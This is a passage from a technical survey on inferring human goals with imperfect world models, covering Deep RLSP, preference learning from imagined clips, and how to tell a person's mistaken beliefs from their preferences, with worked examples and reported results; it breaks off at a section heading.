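The backward model never changes after its initial training, which for most tasks uses a robot moving at random. Strictly, Bayes' rule requires a different backward model for each new policy. Keeping one model probably matters little for these robots, since Lindner and colleagues describe the robots' dynamics as almost deterministic in both directions. They also tried updating the backward model and the features after the initial training, but performance did not improve and sometimes fell considerably.

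### An invented journey

An error in an agent's world model can lead it to misunderstand a person's recorded choices, but the person did make those choices. In Deep RLSP with T = 10, the agent observes only the last of the 11 states in the "demonstration" and infers the other ten using backward models.

Suppose Ana has been standing still on the bridge. The inverse policy correctly predicts that she stood still, but the backward model has a slight bias and places her one metre further upstream at each step back in time. After ten steps, it places her ten metres upstream. Read forward in time, the reconstruction shows her walking ten metres downstream to the bridge, a walk she never took.

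The only feature in this example is Ana's position in metres downstream of the bridge. In the invented past, she moves from −10 to 0, and her positions add up to −55. The forward simulation starts at −10. If the current reward is zero, the simulated Ana has no reason to move either way and on average stays there, for a total of 11 × (−10), or −110. The difference is +55, so the algorithm raises its estimate of how much Ana likes being downstream, and keeps raising it until the simulated Ana also tends to walk that way. With an accurate backward model, both totals would have been zero and the algorithm would have inferred nothing.

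If the backward model had instead shifted every state by the same ten metres, the forward simulation would have started from the shifted position too, and the error would have cancelled. But backward errors can't all be the same size, because the observed state is correct and errors build up as the model steps further back from it. A consistent bias will therefore often look like movement toward the observed state, and the algorithm will attribute that movement to the person's preferences.

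Scheinker's test and Deep RLSP both run a model in two directions and measure the mismatch, but Scheinker attributes it to the model and Deep RLSP to the person's preferences.

### The correction that Deep RLSP leaves out

The update in step 3 is a simplification. For a trajectory that runs from time −T to 0, the exact gradient of its log-likelihood is

Σφ(s_t) − F(s_−T) + Σ (E[F(s')] − F(s_{t+1}))

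φ(s) is the features of state s, and F(s) is the feature total the simulated person is expected to collect from s until time 0. The first two terms are the difference between the backward and forward totals. The third corrects for luck. For each step, it is the average of F over all the states the person's action could have led to, minus F for the state that actually followed. Lindner and colleagues drop this term because it takes a lot of computation and is zero in expectation.

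Shah and colleagues, who derived it, say it is exactly zero if the environment is deterministic and averages out over enough recorded trajectories. Inference from a single observed state in an uncertain world meets neither condition.

In the hiker example, leaving out the correction reverses the agent's conclusion. Suppose she is standing on the far bank in wet boots, so she must have used the ford, which works half the time. For simplicity, assume that the bridge always works and carries no penalty, and that reaching the far bank is the only feature. Someone with no preferences would choose each crossing half the time and get across 75% of the time. Without the correction, the gradient is 1 − 0.75, or +0.25, and the agent concludes that the hiker wanted to get across. The correction is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, which makes the true gradient −0.25. The hiker's choice is evidence against her caring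 about the far bank, because anyone eager to reach it would have taken the bridge.

If the agent also saw the hikers who failed at the ford, their corrections would be +0.5 and the average would be zero. But it sees only a hiker who made it across, so it mistakes her luck for a preference, even though all its models are perfect.

Chance has little effect in the nearly deterministic simulations that Lindner and colleagues used. But the argument for dropping the term in a deterministic world assumes that each state really follows from the one before, and a learned backward model does not guarantee this. In the invented past on the bridge, Ana stands still at −10 and is then at −9, which the real dynamics could not produce. The correction compares where standing still would have left her with where the invented past puts her next. Over the ten steps it adds up to −55, exactly cancelling the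 false preference. With the term in place, the algorithm counts only Ana's actions as evidence, not the movement introduced by the backward model's errors.

Restoring the term would not correct every error. If the inverse policy had predicted that Ana walked downstream, each step would have been physically possible, so the correction would be zero even though she never made that journey. The term also requires a forward model that is reliable at every invented state. Lindner and colleagues report no runs that include the term, so its practical importance for Deep RLSP is unknown.

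One can also use a forward model to check the invented steps. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers where someone is going from a single snapshot. The method traces possible paths backward from the snapshot and weights each step by the probability that a person with a given goal would have moved that way. A step that the dynamics could not produce gets a weight of zero, so it cannot count as evidence. The weights also correct for any bias in how the method proposes earlier states. Ten samples per goal gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000.

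This works in grid puzzles with known rules. It would be hard to apply directly to a robot with deterministic, continuous motion, because almost every predicted past state would lead to something at least slightly different from the next state and get a weight of zero. The agent would have to tolerate small differences. If its forward model were learned, the weights would also be partly wrong.

### What Deep RLSP achieved

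Lindner and colleagues knew that errors in the backward model would compound, so they started with simulated pasts one step long and gradually lengthened them to a maximum of ten steps. They found this curriculum crucial. Results got worse when they extended the pasts to 30 steps. The simulated trajectories looked reasonable for about ten steps, after which the errors became much larger.

They also used the simulator to correct the inverse policy's training data. For each invented step, they put the simulator in the earlier state, carried out the action and recorded what followed. This keeps impossible transitions out of the training data, but they can still enter the evidence about the person because the algorithm adds up the features of the invented past before making the correction.

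The main tests used simulated robots. Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, took between one and 50 states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the true one. For comparison, they tested *AverageFeatures*, which ignores the past and simply rewards the robot for having features like those of the observed state. They also tested GAIL, an imitation method to which they gave the action and the next state as well. With one observed state or transition, the average scores over three runs were:

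| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| HalfCheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful about every task, even from a single state. But AverageFeatures beat it on three of the four tasks and scored more than twice as high on running backward. The state of a running robot includes its speed, so a reward for resembling that state is close to a reward for running. In such a case, simulating the past adds little and introduces the backward model's errors. With ten observed states, Deep RLSP did slightly better than AverageFeatures at running forward, but AverageFeatures still scored higher at running backward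 (12,829 to 7,917).

The pendulum result is weaker than its mean of 303 suggests, because the standard error is 299. One run that nearly succeeded and two that failed completely would produce these figures. A pendulum that moves at random falls over almost immediately, so random movement gave Deep RLSP's backward model no examples of a balanced one, and Lindner and colleagues had to add recordings of an expert balancing it. The method was supposed to infer the behaviour from its result, but it could reconstruct the past only after training on examples of that behaviour. The same difficulty would arise in a home, where random movements would rarely produce a full bookshelf.

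Simulating the past was more useful when the observed state did not directly reveal the goal. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, with hand-supplied features, Deep RLSP behaved correctly wherever the exact algorithm did, while AverageFeatures failed in several of them. In one, Alice has used up a battery to keep a toy train running. AverageFeatures uses only the observed state, in which few batteries are left and the train is running, and wrongly infers that batteries should not be used up. Deep RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run and supplies it with a battery.

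Deep RLSP also did better on two unusual HalfCheetah skills, balancing on one leg and moving in big leaps. From a single state, it learned to balance on the front leg and hop slowly forward, which AverageFeatures never came close to doing. The robot sometimes dropped back on to its feet or fell over. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the ten-step limit causes this, since the algorithm never checks whether the behaviour is stable for longer. A longer past would test stability better, but the backward model is not accurate enough to simulate one.

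The inferred rewards for these skills were also less accurate than the behaviour suggested. The policies that resembled the original skills were ones Deep RLSP had trained only briefly during inference. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies on the finished rewards for much longer, the leaping robot jumped erratically and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. Training policies for longer during inference reduced this problem but required too much computation for the full experiments.

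All these scores come from experiments that used the real environment as the forward simulator, so they don't reflect forward-model error. Lindner and colleagues also tried replacing the simulator with two versions of a learned forward model, but they give no scores for either. In both versions, the inferred reward and policy failed to transfer to the real environment, though they report that in one version both had worked inside the learned model.

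## Goals learned from people's judgements of imagined behaviour

An agent can learn Alice's goals by showing her short clips of possible behaviour and asking which she prefers, instead of inferring them from what she has done. She doesn't have to demonstrate anything, and the agent can find out how she feels about broken vases without anyone breaking a real one. But if the agent makes the clips with its world model, Alice is judging the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

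### From a comparison to a reward

Most methods of this kind assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If R(A) is the total reward of all the steps in clip A, the person prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with clips in place of actions. Under this model, people choose the better of two clips 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 98% of the time if it is better by four. Engineers train a reward model, usually a neural network, until its predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

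The formula constrains only the totals, so it doesn't determine which steps made a clip better. *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) points out that many reward functions fit the same answers, and that with few answers the choice between them can be arbitrary. The paper's method narrows the choice with a world model that predicts how a clip continues. The model's attention weights show which earlier steps the prediction relied on most, and training nudges each step's reward towards a share of the clip's total proportional to its weight. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this reached a success rate of 80% with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed. It also creates another way for errors in the world model to distort the reward. A model that relies on the wrong steps would credit those steps, even if every clip were a real recording.

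### How a false transition reaches the policy

Suppose the agent asks the hiker to compare imagined clips of the two crossings. Reaching the far bank is still worth 10 to her, and using the bridge reduces that by 4. The ford works half the time, but in the world model it works 90% of the time. A clip of a successful fording is worth 10 and a clip of the bridge is worth 6, so she prefers the ford in 98% of those comparisons. When the fording fails, she almost always prefers the bridge. Her answers are right about the clips, but because nine in ten imagined fordings succeed, she picks the ford in 88% of all comparisons. With clips of real crossings, she would pick it in 49%.

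If the reward model's inputs include the outcome, it can learn from these judgements that reaching the far bank is worth 10 and that using the bridge is 4 worse for her than wading. Both numbers are correct, however often the imagined fordings succeed, because the hiker saw each outcome before she judged it. IRL lacks this advantage because it infers rewards from choices she made in the real world. If the reward model's only input is which crossing she took, it attributes the 88% to the crossing itself and gives the ford a reward higher by log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Training on real clips would have made the two rewards almost equal.

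An optimistic world model therefore makes fording look attractive here, whereas in IRL it led the agent to conclude that the hiker disliked fording. The errors also don't cancel as they could in IRL, where the agent could still predict her choices perfectly as long as it kept the faulty model. Even with a flawless reward model, an agent that plans with the same world model will value the ford at 9 and send her across it, although the ford is really worth 5 and the bridge 6.

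### Which clip is more realistic?

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example of an impossible imagined event. Two clips show an agent travelling through a maze from the same start to the same goal. The agent takes seven steps in one clip, but only three in the other because it passes through a wall. A person asked which clip shows the task done better may well choose the shorter one.

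If reaching the goal earns 10 points and each step loses 1 point, the shortcut scores 7 and the valid route 3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will prefer the shortcut 98% of the time. Training on that answer raises the reward model's score for whatever distinguishes the preferred clip, which may include the step into the wall. A planner that uses the same world model then sends the real agent into the wall. This is *model exploitation*, in which a planner chooses behaviour that scores well only because the world model is wrong, and here the person's answer has reinforced it. More answers to the same question would only strengthen the effect.

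Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking which clip is more *realistic*, and training the world model on the answer instead of the reward model. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace a clip's total reward with its log-probability under the world model:

ℓ(A) = Σ log T̂(s'|s,a)

The sum runs over the clip's transitions. When someone rejects the clip with the wall, training makes that transition less probable relative to those in the other clip. The method relies on people being good at spotting violations of physics. To support this, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations, in which generated videos often broke basic physics and people judged this reliably.

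One answer provides very little information about a whole world model. Training from scratch took about a million labels to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. This comparison is rough, because the million labels gave a far lower error on a sliding-tile puzzle (0.01 against 0.66) but a nearly equal one on a box-pushing game.

Repairing an existing model takes far fewer labels. RENEW starts its clips in states where several separately trained models disagree most. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10×10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over the maze raised it to only 93.2%. The advantage was smaller in a 20×20 maze, where RENEW reached 94.9% and even spreading reached 93.2%. On the box-pushing game, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread labels made it worse. But on two tasks with continuous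 motion, even spreading did better when each query compared two candidates.

A program, rather than a person, supplied all of these labels. It had access to the true next state and chose whichever of two predictions was closer to it, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker form of ordinary supervised learning. Each query covered only a single step. People could easily reject a predicted move through a wall, but they might struggle to say which of two incorrect predictions of a scrambled puzzle is closer to the true state.

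Wrong odds are harder to notice than impossible events. A clip of the hiker wading safely across looks realistic whether such crossings succeed 50% or 90% of the time. If she compares a successful crossing with a failed one, the formula sets the probability that she calls the success more realistic equal to the model's probability of success. Training therefore recovers the true odds only if people choose each outcome as often as it really happens. If crossings succeed 80% of the time and people sensibly choose the success every time, training will push the model's estimate towards 100%.

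### Rewards for states that do not exist

A flawed model can also produce states that have no correct reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game called Shooter. The player loses 1 point for firing a bullet and gains 10 for hitting a target or 20 for hitting its bullseye. The shape of the explosion shows which part was hit. The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. For some pixels, the patch is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model draws a malformed explosion that the real game never produces.

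Data from the real game cannot determine this screen's reward, because a reward function could be correct on every screen that can occur and still give this one any value. For planning, the most useful value would probably be 20, because the bullet did hit the bullseye, but that interpretation depends on this model's particular mistake.

Talvitie proves a bound that takes such states into account. It compares the real game with the model when the same actions are carried out in both. At each step, the real reward may differ from the score that the reward function gives to the model's screen. The average error in the predicted value is at most the discounted sum of the average differences. The older bound counts any wrong screen as an error the size of the largest possible reward, but this one counts no error if the score is right, however garbled the screen. The proof assumes that the world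 is deterministic and that actions are chosen without looking at the current state.

The bound is a reason to train the reward function on screens the model generates, each paired with the real reward from the matching step. Talvitie tested this with a world model that was trained to keep its rollouts stable but whose patches were too small. Planning failed with the hand-written perfect reward and did poorly with a reward function trained on real screens. Planning with a reward function trained on the model's screens did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

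However, a reward function trained this way may describe the goal poorly. In the maze, the actions that carry the imagined agent through the wall leave the real one standing in front of it, so the remedy would assign zero reward to a picture of the agent at the goal. If half of the imagined arrivals came through the wall, a reward function that depends only on the current state would assign the goal half its true value. Like the altered costs that Gros and Zanon use in their controllers, this value is useful only with one particular faulty model.

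When people score imagined clips, the reward model trains on states generated by the world model. But the scores depend on how people interpret faulty clips, not on what would really have happened.

### Experiments with hypothetical behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, an early system of this kind. ReQueST designs the clips it shows to the user, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Some clips maximise the predicted reward, to reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Others minimise it, to show unsafe states without the agent having to visit them. The rest are chosen for novelty or for disagreement among several reward models.

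In a navigation task, the agent had to avoid a trap that it rarely came near during training. The agent trained with ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered the trap, while agents that learned only from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. This suggests that asking people about imagined behaviour helps, but it doesn't show that ReQueST is robust to model error, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand. When the agent started from its usual position in tests, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

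Reddy and colleagues used a learned world model for a driving game with image input. ReQueST can balance realism against informativeness by adding a multiple of the clip's log-probability to the quantity it maximises. Ignoring realism was essential in the navigation task, but in the driving game ReQueST produced clips that made no sense, even when the weight on realism was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real frame, and results were best when every later frame followed the model's predictions. The users in all these experiments were programs that labelled clips with the true reward, so no person had to interpret blurry images.

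*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with real people and a first-person 3D game. The agent had to collect three apples without falling off a platform or, in another version, without touching certain red blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours recording the exploration that trained the world model. Scoring the imagined clips took only ten hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

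On the platform, the trained agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one. A standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but it fell off at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them slips by contractors while recording.

The world model's images were often poor. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model generated some in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues restricted where the agent could start.

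Errors in the clips affect the contractors' feedback. Contractors were told to score a clip 0, the same as for looking at a blank wall, if it was too blurry to follow. They were also told to treat a half-transparent apple as absent and an apple that vanished and came back as a new one. These rules fill the gap Talvitie identified by giving values to states that don't exist in the real game, but the values are arbitrary. If a clip dissolves just as the agent reaches the edge of the platform, the contractor gives it a neutral score instead of the lowest one.

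These problems also affected the reward model, whose predictions fluctuated as the apples shimmered. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the world model caused most of the reward model's mistakes, although they could not rule out inconsistent scoring. They had also added a bonus for eating an apple, which the agent received when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent could therefore also receive the bonus when an apple disappeared because of an error in the world model.

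More feedback would probably not have helped much, since performance levelled off after about 250 scored clips. A larger dataset improved the world model, but the shimmering persisted even with 100,000 trajectories, so Rahtz and colleagues attribute it to the network's design. World models have improved much since 2022, though errors still build up over long rollouts.

### More labels or a better model

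*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses how far extra preference labels can make up for a poor world model. Its method, Sim-OPRL, learns a world model from recorded data, keeps it fixed, and asks for preferences between the model's rollouts. The bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one has one part for transition errors and another for reward errors, and extra preferences reduce only the reward part.

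The number of preferences needed is proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable shortfall and ε_T is the part of the shortfall that comes from the world model. If ε is 20 points, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of preferences needed. Once ε_T reaches 20, the bound gives no guarantee for any number of preferences.

To limit the damage from model errors, Pace and colleagues subtract a penalty wherever an ensemble of world models disagrees, both when generating clips and when training the final policy. On a simulation of patients with sepsis, their method, Sim-OPRL, needed about 225 preferences to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, while asking about recorded trajectories took about 640. A method that could try out behaviour in the real environment needed only 75, partly because it could keep improving its world model.

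The theory assumes that people's preferences follow the true reward of whatever a clip shows. This assumption fails when a person misreads a garbled clip, and the penalty then helps only if the ensemble's predictions differ on the garbled part.

### Preferences on world-model output in 2026

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, argue that feedback must come from real users. They say it can't be simulated properly because the real environment's reward function does not correspond to the states in a learned world model. In their method, DROPJ, a user drives a car inside the world model for a few minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

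The reason a person gives for preferring one clip to another determines how strongly that preference counts. With the weights Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, an ordinary preference becomes a target probability of 0.75, which the reward model reaches when it scores the preferred clip log 3, or about 1.1, above the other. A preference based on safety becomes a target of 1, which no finite difference in score can reach, so training keeps widening the gap. They found that these justifications can make the deployed agent significantly safer, but the justifications would also give extra weight to false alarms. If the world model made another car appear from nowhere and the clip ended in a crash, a preference against that clip on safety grounds would receive the strongest label available.

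Other projects use preferences to judge the world models themselves. *WorldReward* (2026) generates pairs of videos from two world models under matched conditions and trains a reward model on about 100,000 preference examples. *WorldPhy* (2026) checks its automatic score for physical plausibility against human choices on 50 pairs of robot videos, and again on 50 pairs from world models absent from its training data. With only 50 pairs in each test, an 80% agreement rate would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

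*ACWM-RM* (2026) notes that some reward models for robot video assess picture quality and whether the robot follows its instructions, but not whether its movements match the numerical actions meant to produce them. Such a model could give a top score to a clip of a robot succeeding at something those actions would never achieve. Comparing the clip with a real recording, if one exists, would expose the mismatch. Engineers can also use an inverse dynamics model to recover the actions from the video, but *ACWM-RM* warns that a model accurate on real video may be unreliable on generated video.

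## Telling the agent's errors from the person's mistaken beliefs

People act on their own beliefs about the world, so even an agent with a perfect dynamics model can misjudge the goals of someone like Ana, who has not heard that the roadworks are over. An agent with a flawed model may instead conclude that she is mistaken when the error is its own.

### Three models of one river

There are now three transition functions to keep apart: the true one, P; the agent's estimate, P̂; and the person's subjective dynamics, P_H. Her choices reveal the values she expects under P_H. If the agent assumes that she shares its own model, the earlier formula for the inferred reward applies with P_H in place of P:

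R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ (P_H − P̂)(s'|s,a) V_H(s')

where V_H is the value she expects from each state, given her beliefs. The true dynamics do not appear. What distorts the inferred goal is the disagreement between the agent and the person, whichever of them is right.

In the original example, the hiker correctly believed that the ford works half the time, while the agent's model put it at 90%. Suppose instead that the river has fallen since her last visit, so the agent's 90% is correct and her belief is out of date. She makes the same choices as before, and the agent still puts her dislike of fording at 4.

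| Ford really works | Hiker believes | Agent's model | Inferred feeling about fording (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | −4 |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | −4 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the third row, the agent infers the hiker's goal correctly because it shares her mistaken belief about the river. An agent can best infer her goal by using her model of the world, but it needs an accurate model to act on that goal well. If she is mistaken, an agent that uses a single model for both tasks will get at least one of them wrong.

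Comparing the agent's predictions with real crossings would distinguish the first row from the second. In the second row, the agent's predictions match every real crossing, but the goal it infers is still wrong by 4. It values the ford at −4 + 9 = 5 and the bridge at 6, so it sends her over the bridge, which leaves her worse off by 3.

Allowing for mistaken beliefs creates the opposite risk. Suppose the agent knows that the hiker is neutral about wading, and it relies on its own 90% estimate. It infers from her choices that she thinks the ford works half the time, and treats this as a mistake to correct. Leading her to the ford gains her 3 if the river has fallen, but loses her 1 if the agent's model is wrong. The agent has inferred her belief correctly in both cases, and the harm comes from assuming that its own model is correct.

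### Why choices alone cannot settle it

Even if the agent knew the river perfectly, it would have trouble telling the hiker's beliefs from her tastes. Let p be the success rate she expects from wading and w be how much she likes wading. If she takes the bridge 73% of the time, every pair with w + 10p = 5 fits her choices exactly. She may be neutral about wading and believe the success rate is 50%, or she may know the true rate of 90% and dislike wading by 4, or p and w may lie anywhere in between.

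A change in the inferred reward can offset any change in her believed dynamics, just as it offset the agent's model error. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that estimating beliefs and rewards together can't recover either without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. They show, more generally, that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even when the agent knows the person's policy and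 the environment perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours implausible accounts of a person's behaviour. Describing her as wanting nothing and just following her policy is about as simple as any description that fits. Flipping the sign of both the true reward and the planner describes her as wanting the opposite of what she really wants and pursuing it perfectly backwards, and this description is hardly more complex than the true one. To exclude it, the agent needs what they call *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible reward or a roughly rational person, and it can't learn these from behaviour.

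False beliefs can explain fewer patterns of behavior than arbitrary planners can, because probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1. If the hiker is neutral about wading, beliefs about the ford can explain her taking the bridge anywhere from 2% to 99.8% of the time. Someone who fords 999 times in 1,000 falls outside that range, so she must have some liking for wading. Within this wide range, simplicity can't be used to choose between a false belief and a distaste for wading, since each takes one number to describe.

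### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman and colleagues were mainly trying to make better use of scarce data. Their method maximises the log-probability of everything in the demonstrations:

Σ [log π(a|s) + log P(s'|s,a)]

The first term depends on the reward and on the person's believed dynamics, and the second depends only on the real dynamics. The algorithm starts by estimating transitions from counts. It then repeatedly solves for the person's Q values, calculates how each parameter affects them, and moves all the parameters in the direction that makes the data more likely.

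A person's choices can carry information about transitions that nobody has recorded. If people keep walking the long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross. To use this information, the experiments give P_H and P the same parameters, which assumes that the person knows the true dynamics.

The test used a simulated traveller on a grid taken from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. The algorithm jointly estimated 45 transition parameters and only two reward weights, one for image brightness and one for reaching the goal. It therefore had to attribute any avoidance of the forest that the dark colour didn't explain to the transition probabilities. This joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that relied on transition counts, and its transition model was more accurate. It also predicted behaviour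 better on a second map.

Sharing parameters makes the agent's world model less accurate when the person is mistaken. Suppose that fording succeeds 90% of the time, the hiker believes it succeeds 50% of the time, and the agent watches 100 crossings. She fords 27 times and gets across on 24 of them. If the agent knows that she neither likes nor dislikes wading and fits one success rate to both her choices and the outcomes, the most likely rate is 52%. This estimate is close to her false belief, despite 24 successes in 27 attempts, because with 10 at stake even a small change in the success rate would greatly change how often she fords.

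If the agent also estimates her taste for wading, it gets a nearly correct success rate of 89% but a taste of −3.9. Her mistake distorts the estimates of whichever parameters the agent is free to adjust.

The general form of the method allows the two sets of parameters to be separated, which removes the contamination but leaves the estimate of her beliefs unconstrained. Herman and colleagues left distinguishing the expert's beliefs from the real dynamics to future work, noting that an agent that could do so might outperform the expert.

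### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

In their 2018 work on subjective dynamics, Reddy and colleagues split the problem into two stages. The agent first watches a person attempt tasks whose goals it knows, and infers what she thinks her actions do. It then uses those beliefs to infer her goals on new tasks.

For each known task i, the algorithm learns the Q values that best explain her actions, while one model of her beliefs serves for all the tasks. The two have to be consistent, so it penalises the gap

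δ(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − Σ P_H(s'|s,a)[R_i(s,a,s') + γV_i(s')]

and minimises −log π(a|s) over the recorded actions plus a multiple of δ² over states and actions. Recorded transitions play no part in estimating P_H, because they show what happened and not what she expected to happen.

Watching a person do one task with a known goal is not enough to identify her beliefs about what her actions do. If the agent sees her heading for a single target, it can explain everything she does by assuming she believes every action takes her straight there. That belief would not explain her behaviour when the target moves, so demonstrations on several tasks rule it out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs to those in which a person expects one action to do what another really does.

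The first simulated user moved around a 7×7 grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move her down. Each of the 49 squares was a possible target. The learned beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks, and they were much easier to learn when the scrambling was the same on every square than when it varied. Restricting the learned beliefs to mix-ups between actions helped when the scrambling was uniform but had mixed effects when it varied.

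Another simulated user steered an object that had inertia, but she acted as though it had none and her keys set its velocity directly. She overshot the target and oscillated around it. From her failures on 49 tasks, the algorithm correctly inferred both beliefs.

The experiment most relevant to goal inference reused the grid with scrambled controls. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew what her buttons did, failed to learn her reward. The same algorithm learned it accurately when it used her estimated beliefs about the controls in place of the real dynamics. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at once, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the user's actual beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

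Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a known task, with five attempts at each. The algorithm searched for the version of the game's physics in which their play would have made the most sense. It found one that ran more slowly than the real game, meaning that players were acting as if gravity were weaker than it is.

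The agent used this to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, it inferred where they expected to go and chose the action that would actually take them there. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while agreement that it had carried out their actions hardly changed.

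The study tested assistance, not reward inference, and its success is weaker evidence about people's beliefs than it seems. People might play as if the game were slow because they can't react fast enough, even if they know exactly how hard gravity pulls. Unassisted players managed only 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 with help. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but find them too demanding to plan with. The distinction may not matter for assistance, but it would matter to an agent deciding whether to correct someone's beliefs.

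The method also assumes that the agent has the real dynamics, either given or learned separately. In these experiments, the agent had the simulator. With a flawed world model, it could identify the player's intended destination correctly and still choose an action that misses it. If the agent assumed that the player's only mistake was confusing one action with another, the flaw would also affect the beliefs it inferred, because that assumption defines the player's beliefs in terms of what the agent thinks each action does.

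### A prior on how accurate the person is

Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the expert's believed dynamics together, but add a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing her choices, about how accurate her beliefs are. The algorithm maximises the average of

log π(a|s) + λ log P_H(s'|s,a)

over the recorded transitions. At λ = 0, her beliefs can be anything that helps explain her choices. As λ grows, they have to predict what really happened.

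Wei and colleagues describe Herman and colleagues' algorithm as roughly the case with little or no prior. That description fits the algorithm's general form, but when belief and reality share parameters, as in Herman and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm's objective is exactly this one with λ = 1. The 52% estimate in the hiker example is therefore also the estimate for λ = 1. Raising λ to 10 gives 63%, and raising it to 100 gives 86%, close to the 89% of fordings that succeeded.

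Surprisingly, a strong prior makes the learned *policy* robust. Like Zeng and colleagues, Wei and colleagues split the log-likelihood into a simpler objective and a term for the model's error on the states and actions that the expert visited. A strong prior (large λ) makes the error term negligible. The simpler objective is the total reward of the expert's recorded trajectories minus the value that the learner expects to obtain in the learned model. Lowering that expected value raises the objective, so training pushes the model towards dynamics in which the learner does badly. The prior holds the model to the recorded outcomes where there are data, so training can make it pessimistic only about everything else. Such a model would tend to predict failure at a ford that nobody had tried, and the learner would keep to the bridge. This pessimism protects the learner from model exploitation without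 the usual explicit penalty for uncertainty.

With a weak prior, training can instead produce false dynamics that make the expert's actions look good. Wei and colleagues saw this on a 5×5 grid where the expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. At λ = 0.001, the imagined paths included many illegal diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. Higher values of λ reduced these moves and improved the inferred reward. When rewards were expressed as probabilities that sum to 1 over the grid, the goal should have received 1. It received 0.21 at λ = 0.001, 0.43 at λ = 0.5 and 0.41 at λ = 10, compared with 0.36 from a method that learned the dynamics first and then fixed them.

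They also tested two versions of the algorithm in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three running and hopping robots with three datasets each. The agent had ten expert trajectories plus a larger set of recorded transitions, and they weighted the accuracy term 100 times as heavily as the term that makes the model adversarial. Their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of the nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, HalfCheetah with the "medium-replay" data, the method of Zeng and colleagues was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suspect that those data covered so little of the expert's behaviour that training against worst-case dynamics made the agent too cautious. The version that solves the full joint problem outperformed the simplified one in seven settings but was less stable during training.

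These scores measure how well the robots move, and neither experiment involved an expert with false beliefs. A strong prior on accuracy assumes the person's beliefs are correct, so it can't help when they are wrong. The agent would again mistake the hiker's outdated belief for a distaste for wading. The pessimistic part of the model doesn't show what she believes either, since it comes from training against the learner. Wei and colleagues leave priors suited to biased or mistaken people as an open problem.

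### What can separate a belief from a taste

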